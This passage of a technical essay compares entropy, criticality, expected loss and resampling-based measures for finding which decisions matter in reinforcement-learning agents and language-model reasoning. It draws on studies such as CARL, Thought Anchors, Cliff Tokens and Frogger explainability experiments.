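The headline 72 per cent reduction in updated actions comes from the last row. Total compute falls by much less, because CARL still has to run the agent to collect actions, and in the last row it collected 23 per cent more than GRPO. With up to 10 actions, training took 404 GPU-hours with CARL and 423 with GRPO. Another version of CARL took 253 GPU-hours and was about as accurate as GRPO.

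Branching by entropy contributes to the result. When Shen and colleagues branched at random states instead, accuracy fell from 60.5 to 58.1 per cent, which is below GRPO. Credit assignment mattered more. When the algorithm still branched by entropy but gave every action in a run the same credit, accuracy fell to 55.0 per cent. Shen and colleagues compared branching by entropy only with random branching, so their results don't show how much better the agent would have done if the algorithm had branched where measured criticality was highest.

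### Why the sign flips

CARL's criticality is the square root of the weighted variance that Spielberg and Azaria suggest, except for the greedy continuation. It is on-policy, so it covers only actions the policy would sample, and this links it to entropy for any agent.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rest of the episode is deterministic. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks one of a group of actions that all lead to the same outcome, and suppose $p$ is at least one half. The rewards vary most if that outcome is a complete success and all the other actions fail completely, or the reverse. So

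$$C(s) \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

| Share of probability on actions with the same outcome | Highest possible criticality |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 |

A criticality above 0.4 therefore requires $p$ to be below 80 per cent, and the entropy over whole actions must then be above 0.50 nats. In other words, a decisive agent can't have a highly critical state by this definition, even if a wrong action would be a disaster. Part of the correlation between criticality and entropy follows from the definition, and the experiment could hardly have found the opposite. (Dividing by length loosens the connection, which may be one reason why the measured correlation is not stronger.)

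The reverse does not hold, because an agent can spread its probability over many actions that all lead to the same result. He and colleagues prove a similar one-sided limit for tokens. The choice of a token can't contain more information about the final reward than the token's entropy, and it may contain none.

Like the weighted variance, CARL's criticality is zero on all three traffic lights after training. Before training, when the agent picks all four directions with equal probability, criticality is 0.43 on green, 0.43 on red and 0 on yellow, which is correct. Entropy is 1.39 on all three, so it does not distinguish them.

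As the agent learns, criticality on green and red falls to zero, although a wrong move there still does as much harm as before. This suits CARL, which aims to find states where more practice could still change the agent's results, not dangers the agent already avoids. Entropy is a worse guide than criticality here, even for training. It is still 1.10 on red after training, so if CARL used entropy, it would keep sampling actions at red lights and find that the sampled actions all earn the same reward.

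### What else makes entropy high

Much of the entropy in a language model's reasoning comes from choices of wording. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for "planning tokens", the words a model uses to decide what to do next. They collected phrases of three to five words, such as "let's try a different approach", from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. They counted every token in the remaining phrases as a planning token.

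More than half the planning tokens were in the top 30 per cent by entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in that high-entropy group were planning tokens. Many of the others had high entropy because the model could phrase a step or write out a calculation in different ways without changing the plan.

Planning tokens are rare, so this is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems. The two figures imply that planning tokens make up less than 6 per cent of all tokens, and that a high-entropy token is at least 1.7 times as likely as an average token to be one. High entropy is therefore a weak sign of planning. The definition of planning tokens also depends on familiar phrases, so it misses plans in unusual words and includes stock phrases that change nothing.

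Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding entropy at every token while training a 7B model. Entropy rose as intended, but accuracy was lower than without the reward on five of six benchmarks, in one case 57.4 per cent compared with 77.6. When they instead gave extra credit to planning tokens, accuracy improved on all six.

A solution's length can also be mistaken for a signal in its entropy. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank solutions by the summed entropy of the 0.5 per cent of tokens where it is highest, so a longer solution can score higher because more of its tokens are counted. A model fine-tuned on the top fifth of solutions by this score reached an average accuracy of 31.3 per cent, compared with 31.8 for the full set and 23.9 for a random fifth.

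But the sum always covers 0.5 per cent of a solution's tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the average entropy of the same tokens could not separate good solutions from bad ones, which suggests that much of the score's usefulness comes from length. Choosing the longest fifth gave 29.1 per cent. The entropy of the forks seems to add only about two points beyond length, out of the seven gained over random choice.

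Other researchers treat falling entropy as a sign of a good solution. *ERR+* (2026) reports that average entropy drops steadily after an early period of exploration in correct solutions but stays high in incorrect ones, and its training method rewards the drops. This is consistent with the work on forking tokens, since a good solution may have high entropy at a few forks and low entropy in the steps that follow. But that work uses entropy to judge the importance of a step, while *ERR+* uses it to judge the quality of a whole solution. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) points out a gap that affects the second use, since entropy is computed from the model's own predictions and correctness depends on an answer outside the model.

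### Removing the low-entropy steps

If low-entropy steps are routine, a model should be able to do without them. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* reports that removing 80 per cent of the low-entropy steps from a chain of reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the final answer, while removing high-entropy steps or steps chosen at random greatly reduced it.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such claims with six models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. It kept part of a model's reasoning, deleted the rest and made the model answer immediately. Its review of earlier work finds no consensus on what entropy captures. Some papers recommend removing the low-entropy parts, others recommend keeping them, and few of these papers compare their results with random deletion.

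Neither rule reliably beat random deletion of sentences. For one model on the 2025 AIME problems, with at least half the reasoning deleted, the results were:

| Sentences kept | Share of the original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Random | 78 to 90% |
| Highest entropy | 60 to 89% |
| Lowest entropy | 40 to 79% |

Over the full range of deletion rates, keeping high-entropy sentences was worse than keeping random ones for all six models on these problems. Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help in mathematics, because digits tend to have low entropy. A model about to write a digit has only ten to choose from. Low-entropy tokens lost their advantage when numbers were excluded, and they had none outside mathematics.

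This is strong evidence against using entropy to decide which text to keep, but weaker evidence about which choices matter. A sentence stating the result of a calculation may be essential to the final answer even though the model was always going to write it. Deleting it shows that its content is needed, but not that anything depended on a choice made there.

### Sampling a step again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, separate these two kinds of importance. They studied a 14B reasoning model's solutions to 10 hard mathematics problems, which it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the 20 solutions averaged about 144 sentences.

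Their first method stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times. Sentences containing calculations changed the answers most. The second method let the model continue to the end, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. They then discarded the runs in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning, and compared the final answers:

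$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A \mid S)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when sentence $S$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when a sentence $T$ with a different meaning replaces it. By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked, while calculations mattered less.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each would give 20, the answer the model pursues at first. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Deciding to check the first answer could change the outcome, while the arithmetic of the check would follow almost automatically from that decision.

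Discarding similar sentences also makes Bogdan and colleagues' measure depend less on decisiveness than CARL's does. If a model writes a certain sentence 95 per cent of the time and fails whenever it writes something else, CARL's criticality is at most 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues' measure directly compares outcomes when the model writes that sentence and when it writes something else, so the rarity of the alternative does not reduce the score. But only about five of 100 runs would contain an alternative, and if the model never wrote one, no comparison would be possible.

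A researcher could write the alternative by hand, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text the model had not written had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. This is a practical reason to use only alternatives the model generates itself, even though doing so hides the effect of those the model avoids.

The same approach works for single tokens. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training of a language model, defines a pivotal token as one that sharply changes the probability of a correct final answer. The method for finding these tokens samples many completions from the start and end of a stretch of text to estimate the probability of success at each point. If the two estimates differ by enough, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part until only single tokens remain.

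In one example, GPT-4o had a 31 per cent chance of solving a problem. Choosing the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success likely, but a later token with a probability of 0.12 put it at risk again. Many other tokens had low probabilities but were not pivotal. According to the report, pivotal tokens are often not errors, because a model may choose a valid method that it carries out less reliably than another.

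The most likely alternatives at those two positions had probabilities of 0.66 and 0.88. These figures give an entropy of at least 0.74 nats at the first position and about 0.37 at the second. The threshold of 0.672 that Wang, Yu and colleagues used would therefore have included the first pivotal token and missed the second. The comparison is rough because their threshold came from a different model, but it shows how a token can decide the outcome without being among the most uncertain.

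### Decisive and wrong

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, connect entropy and resampling on a larger scale. They sampled 64 completions at every token position in 1,610 solutions by seven models, stopping early only in solutions that seemed beyond recovery. They found 709 "cliffs", which are tokens after which the estimated probability of success drops by more than a threshold that varies between 0.18 and 0.24.

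The cliffs generally seem to be real. When Llama-3.1-8B failed a school-level mathematics problem, new completions starting just before the first cliff in its solution succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those starting just after it.

Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the token was the model's first choice and the entropy was below 0.056 nats. All but six of the other cliffs they found had entropy above that threshold.

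| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs | Share of all tokens meeting the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 74.3% |

Cliffs are more common where entropy is high. A higher-entropy token is about 29 times as likely to be a cliff as a deterministic one in the small Llama model, compared with 2.4 times as likely in Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their failures shift from unlucky sampling to choices they make with near certainty.

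That conclusion has a problem. An entropy below 0.056 means that the model gives its first choice a probability above 99 per cent. The probability of success just before the token is an average over all the tokens the model might write next, so a token this likely can lower it by at most 0.01, far below the threshold for a cliff.

The deterministic cliffs are therefore probably errors in the estimates. Even when the true chance of success stays at one half, estimates from two sets of 64 completions will differ by more than the threshold about three times in a thousand, so a solution with many hundreds of tokens can contain a false cliff by chance. Ko and colleagues' training experiment is consistent with this explanation, since training models against deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training against the other cliffs and hardly changed the tokens' probabilities.

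Models can be decisive and wrong, but resampling can't reveal this as a sudden drop in the chance of success, because a model that is almost sure to take a wrong turn already has a low chance before the turn. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) finds signs of such decisive errors by comparing high-entropy and low-entropy stretches of 32 tokens at similar positions in the same solution. When the model restarted from a low-entropy stretch of an incorrect solution, it tended to fail again. It succeeded more often from a high-entropy stretch. Words that announce a conclusion were also especially common at low-entropy positions in incorrect solutions.

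Shen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops searching too soon. The task was to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. An agent trained with GRPO read that she and Rodney Crowell had married in 1979 and gave his name. An agent trained with CARL searched once more and found that she had married John Leventhal in 1995.

Suppose an agent answered "Rodney Crowell" every time it read that first sentence. Its action entropy would be close to zero, and so would its criticality, because every sampled action would earn the same reward, zero. Yet the agent would have failed because it decided to stop searching. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CARL does worse than GRPO in such cases, since it won't try alternatives where the model is confidently wrong. For tasks an agent starts out bad at, they recommend training it on worked examples first, so that it is uncertain at some steps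 where exploring could help.

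## Using decisiveness and importance together

A state's entropy and importance together support claims about the agent that neither supports alone, and they give a supervisor a better idea of what to check.

### What each combination supports

| Entropy | Importance | What one can claim about the agent | What a supervisor should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | It reliably takes one action, and another action could cost a lot | Whether the action it takes is the right one |
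| Low | Low | It has a habit, and no other single action would be much worse | Whether anyone relies on the habit |
| High | High | It varies its action, and at least one available action is much worse than the best | How much probability falls on the bad actions |
| High | Low | It varies its action, and any action would do | Whether the estimate of importance is right |

Low entropy with high importance does not show that an agent is choosing correctly. An agent that wrongly went up on every red light would have an entropy of zero and an importance of 1 there, the same values as an agent that correctly goes up on every green.

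The traffic-light agent always goes left on yellow, but not because left is better. A low importance score also covers only one action at a time, so a supervisor should test combinations of failures. For example, a car with two chances to turn away from a cliff goes over only if it misses both.

High entropy with high importance is the hardest case to judge. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, a person would needlessly take control from the trained traffic-light agent on red. An untrained agent that picks all four directions equally often also has high entropy on red, and the importance is the same, but it takes the bad action, going up, a quarter of the time. The two agents differ in how much probability they put on that action.

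### Expected loss

Expected loss measures this directly. It takes each action's shortfall from the best action and averages the shortfalls, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$L(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(\max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a') - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big)$$

The expected loss is what the agent would gain on average by taking the best action this once and then following its policy as usual. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, calls the amount by which a single action falls short of the best one its regret. If a policy picks all actions equally often, the expected loss equals the value of the best action minus the mean value of all the actions.

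Suppose an agent has two actions in each of three states, one right and one wrong:

| State | Chance of the wrong action | Cost of the wrong action | Entropy in nats | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | 0.06 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A reviewer who starts with the most uncertain state will go to B, although the agent loses twice as much in A. Starting with the lowest entropy doesn't solve the problem, because A and C tie, and C is hardly worth reviewing. Ranking by importance puts A first but ties B with C, because a mistake is equally bad in both, even though the agent makes it fifty times as often in B.

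On the red light, the traffic-light agent has an entropy of 1.10 nats and an expected loss of zero. If it went up on red one time in a hundred, its entropy would rise to 1.14 and its expected loss to 0.01. If the penalty were 1,000 points instead of one, the expected loss would be 10, but the entropy would still be 1.14.

Expected loss also limits how often an agent can make large mistakes. If it averages 0.01 over a run, the agent can take an action that loses a point or more in at most 1 per cent of steps, since a higher rate would push the average above 0.01. Walsh proves a similar bound for mistakes in states where the best action beats the second-best by a given margin. Unlike the first bound, Walsh's does not cover the red light, where three actions tie for best.

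A state can have a low expected loss and still be unsafe. The trained traffic-light agent has an expected loss of zero on all three lights because it never makes a mistake. An engineer who wants to find where a broken actuator would do harm still needs to know each state's importance.

### When the agent's own values are wrong

The expected-loss calculation depends on correct action values. If a reviewer uses a greedy agent's own values, the expected loss is zero in every state, because the agent always takes the action it rates highest. An agent that is confidently wrong will usually have wrong values too, so a calculation based on them won't reveal its mistakes.

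In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) deliberately built an agent with this kind of problem. It plays a version of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs to reach a lily pad. Reaching a lily pad earns 5,000 points, and the penalty for most deaths is 200. For this "fear-water" agent, they raised the penalty for dying in the river to 10,000 and gave it less reason to explore. In 2,000 test games, it never died in the river, but it also never completed a level. Cars usually hit it as it left the strip of grass beside the water.

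The fear-water agent's values were badly wrong even by the standard of its own rewards, and it had settled firmly on a poor strategy. A second agent, with the same eyesight and the usual penalty, reached level 4.6 on average. Completing a level takes two lily pads, so this agent collected about seven per game, and it died in the river about 1.2 times per game. Without discounting, its play would be worth roughly 24,000 points under the fear-water agent's rewards, while the fear-water agent's own play was worth about −1,100.

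To detect such a mistake, a reviewer needs information from outside the agent's value estimates. This can come from trying the other actions in a simulator, from a better-trained agent, or from a person who knows the task.

### Showing people more than one property

Sequeira and Gervasio built the Frogger agents to test whether people understand an agent better when they see several aspects of its behaviour. Their framework identifies "interestingness elements", moments that may be worth a person's attention, based on how often the agent has been in a state, how certain its choice of action is, whether the state is better or worse than those around it, and which sequences of actions lead from bad states to good ones.

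The framework measures certainty as a rescaled entropy and keeps it separate from the values. This separates decisiveness from expected return but leaves out importance, because the values measure how good a state is, not how much depends on the action. The framework computes the entropy from counts of the agent's actions in 2,000 training games and the 2,000 test games. Since the agents chose greedily in the test games, an "uncertain" state is mostly one where the agent tried many actions while learning.

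The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six sets of videos, and each set used one of eleven rules to choose the clips. The clips showed three agents: the fear-water agent, the well-performing "optimised" agent, and a "high-vision" agent that saw cars from too far away and crossed the road too cautiously. People then rated how much help each agent needed. The table compares their ratings with the number of lives the agents lost, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

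| Clips shown | Optimised agent | High-vision agent |
|---|---|---|
| States where the agent was certain | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| States where the agent was uncertain | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Half of each | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Showing people a mixture of certain and uncertain states gave them a much better idea of the optimised agent than showing either kind alone. For the high-vision agent, the mixture was no better than uncertain states alone. The mixture was also worse than certain states alone for comparing the agents with one another. The mismatch between people's ratings and the agents' relative need for help was 0.02 with certain states, 0.06 with the mixture and 0.21 with uncertain states.

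The first comparison does not show whether any selection of clips could reveal the fear-water agent's problem. Every rule scored 0.98 or 0.99 for this agent, but the scores would have been about the same whatever people answered, because the agent lost exactly three lives in every game and the distance between a spread of human ratings and a single fixed number is always close to 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single element works for every agent, and that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. But adding more elements doesn't always help. Videos with one clip of each of six types led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, which the researchers attribute to confusion. Nobody had told the participants why each clip was there, and the researchers suggest adding short descriptions. The same advice applies to entropy and importance, since a viewer who sees an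 undecided agent can't tell from the clip whether its choice matters.

The later IxDRL toolkit has seven scores, including separate ones for confidence and riskiness. Sequeira and Gervasio did not run a user study with it, but their examples show how a designer might use the scores. For a one-legged robot, confidence in the foot joint's action was highest when the robot was preparing to jump and lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Confidence was higher where the action mattered more, as one would hope after maximum-entropy training.

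In a StarCraft II battle, an agent that was usually sure how to use its aircraft suddenly became unsure. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the enemy's main building while the ground units attacked other troops. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the drop in decisiveness to the aircraft having to help the ground units, and note that such a moment could lead to losses. The toolkit can't show how much was at stake, because its riskiness score for this agent uses only action probabilities.

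### Adding the agent's goals

We can't tell what an agent is trying to achieve from entropy and importance alone, even when both are correctly measured. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who introduced the traffic light, ask a person to write down possible goals, which they call desires. A desire is a set of states and an action the agent should take in them, such as going up on green. The observed behaviour then shows how often the agent takes that action when it has the chance.

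This works well for the traffic light. The agent always goes up on green and never goes up on red, so it fulfils both desires, and no desire applies to yellow. If a model merges yellow with green, the probability of going up in the merged group falls to a tenth, which reveals the fault that average entropy did not. The method handles all three lights correctly because a person has already decided which of them matter.

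Most of the time, an agent is not yet in a position to fulfil a desire. The researchers therefore define its intention $I_d(s)$ as the probability that it will go on to fulfil desire $d$ from state $s$, and attribute the intention to the agent only if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They report the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention and the average probability that it will fulfil an intention once it has one.

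One test of this used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, an agent had an intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91 per cent. An agent that acted at random also had a high probability of fulfilling its intentions, so it would have seemed purposeful on that measure alone, but it very rarely had an intention (less than 0.1 per cent of the time in another kitchen).

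To explain why the agent took an action, the method calculates how much the action raises the intention:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_d(s') \mid s,a\big] - I_d(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The expected increase can miss an important action when the agent is decisive. Before the agent reaches a state where it can fulfil the desire, $I_d(s)$ is already an average over the actions it usually takes. If it always takes the same action, the expected increase from that action is exactly zero, even if every alternative would make success impossible. In one published example, an agent holding a dish takes soup from a finished pot. It can't deliver soup without doing this, yet the expected increase is only 0.01.

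Comparing the action with its alternatives would give a measure of importance for that goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't make this comparison reliably for actions the agent rarely or never takes, because it contains only observed behaviour. The method also can't explain behaviour that serves a goal nobody has written down. They still prefer goals supplied by people, and warn that inferring goals from low entropy can produce nonsensical explanations.

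### Spending advice where mistakes matter

When one agent teaches another, the teacher's action values provide an independent check on the student. Clouse had used the difference between a learner's own best and worst values to estimate how confident the learner was. Torrey and Taylor calculated the same difference from the values of a fully trained teacher, where it is a better measure of importance. They compared four ways for a teacher to spend a limited amount of advice:

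- **Early advising:** advise in the first states the student meets.
- **Importance advising:** advise only where importance is above a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting:** have the student announce its action, and advise only if the state is important and the teacher would act differently.
- **Predictive advising:** do the same, but predict the student's action from its past behaviour.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When the teacher and student used the same simple description of the game, importance advising helped students learn slightly but significantly faster than early advising, and mistake correcting helped more than either. Predictive advising did about as well as mistake correcting, although the teacher predicted only 79 per cent of actions correctly.

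The case for combining importance with the student's behaviour is clearest when a weak teacher, which averaged about 2,600 points, advised a student able to reach 3,800. Importance advising was no better than no advice, while mistake correcting and predictive advising still helped. A teacher's values evidently don't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as the teacher doesn't use up its advice on things the student already does right.

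Predictive advising needs fairly accurate predictions of the student's actions. In one pairing the teacher predicted only 61 per cent of them correctly, and predictive advising fell slightly behind importance advising. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, accuracy was between 44 and 59 per cent, and predictive advising had no clear advantage over the simpler methods. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best. This favours methods with a threshold over early advising, which has none.

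Mistake correcting could be more precise. Suppose a teacher always goes down on red and its student goes left, which is harmless. The teacher would still give advice, because the light is important and the actions differ. If the teacher instead based its advice on how much worse the student's action is than the best one, according to the teacher's values, it would advise only students that go up.

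*Learning to Teach* (2017) points out that human students, such as game players receiving hints from a system, are unlikely to announce each move in advance. It develops methods that don't require this, including one in which the teacher learns when to give advice.

### When a single score is enough

According to Walsh, a single confidence score is not enough when two situations have the same score but need different actions. A supervisor with many states to review might still prefer one number, but anyone who sees only the score must treat both situations alike and will be wrong in at least one.

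In Walsh's example, a system has a confidence of 0.90 in two situations. In one, its evidence comes from a clean source, and in the other from a fragile one. It can act, verify first, or abstain:

| Source of the evidence | Value of acting | Value of verifying | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Fragile | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |

The best choice is to act on clean evidence and verify fragile evidence. If both situations are equally common, this earns 0.425 on average. With only the confidence score, the best available rule is always to verify, which earns 0.35. The difference of 0.075 is the regret caused by using the score alone. For a group $C$ of situations $H$ with the same score, the general formula is

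$$\Delta(C) = \sum_{H \in C} P(H) \max_a U(a \mid H) - \max_a \sum_{H \in C} P(H)\, U(a \mid H)$$

where $P(H)$ is the probability of a situation and $U(a \mid H)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in it.

The result assumes that the payoffs are known and fixed, that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that everyone with the same score gets the same action. It covers a single decision, so it doesn't account for any use the extra information might have in later ones. It also assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties. If two situations seem to need different actions only because of that rule, some action is best in both and the regret is zero.

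We can apply the formula to the reviewer choosing between states A and C, which have the same entropy. Suppose the two states are equally common, and each check prevents the mistake but lowers the gain by 0.2. Checking only A then gains 0.4 on average, checking both gains 0.305, and checking neither gains 0. A reviewer who sees only the entropy can't distinguish A from C, and so gains at least 0.095 less on average than one who checks only A.

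A single score is good enough if situations with the same score call for the same action, so Walsh's argument does not rule out all single scores. Expected loss meets this condition in this example, since the reviewer should check a state exactly when its expected loss is above 0.2.

For other decisions, expected loss does not distinguish between some states that need different treatment. It is zero both at a forced move and at a green light where the agent never errs, but a backup against faulty controls would be useful only at the green light. Importance differs between these two states. The trained agent has the same expected loss and the same importance on red as on green, so someone predicting its next move also needs the entropy to know that the move is predictable on green but not on red.
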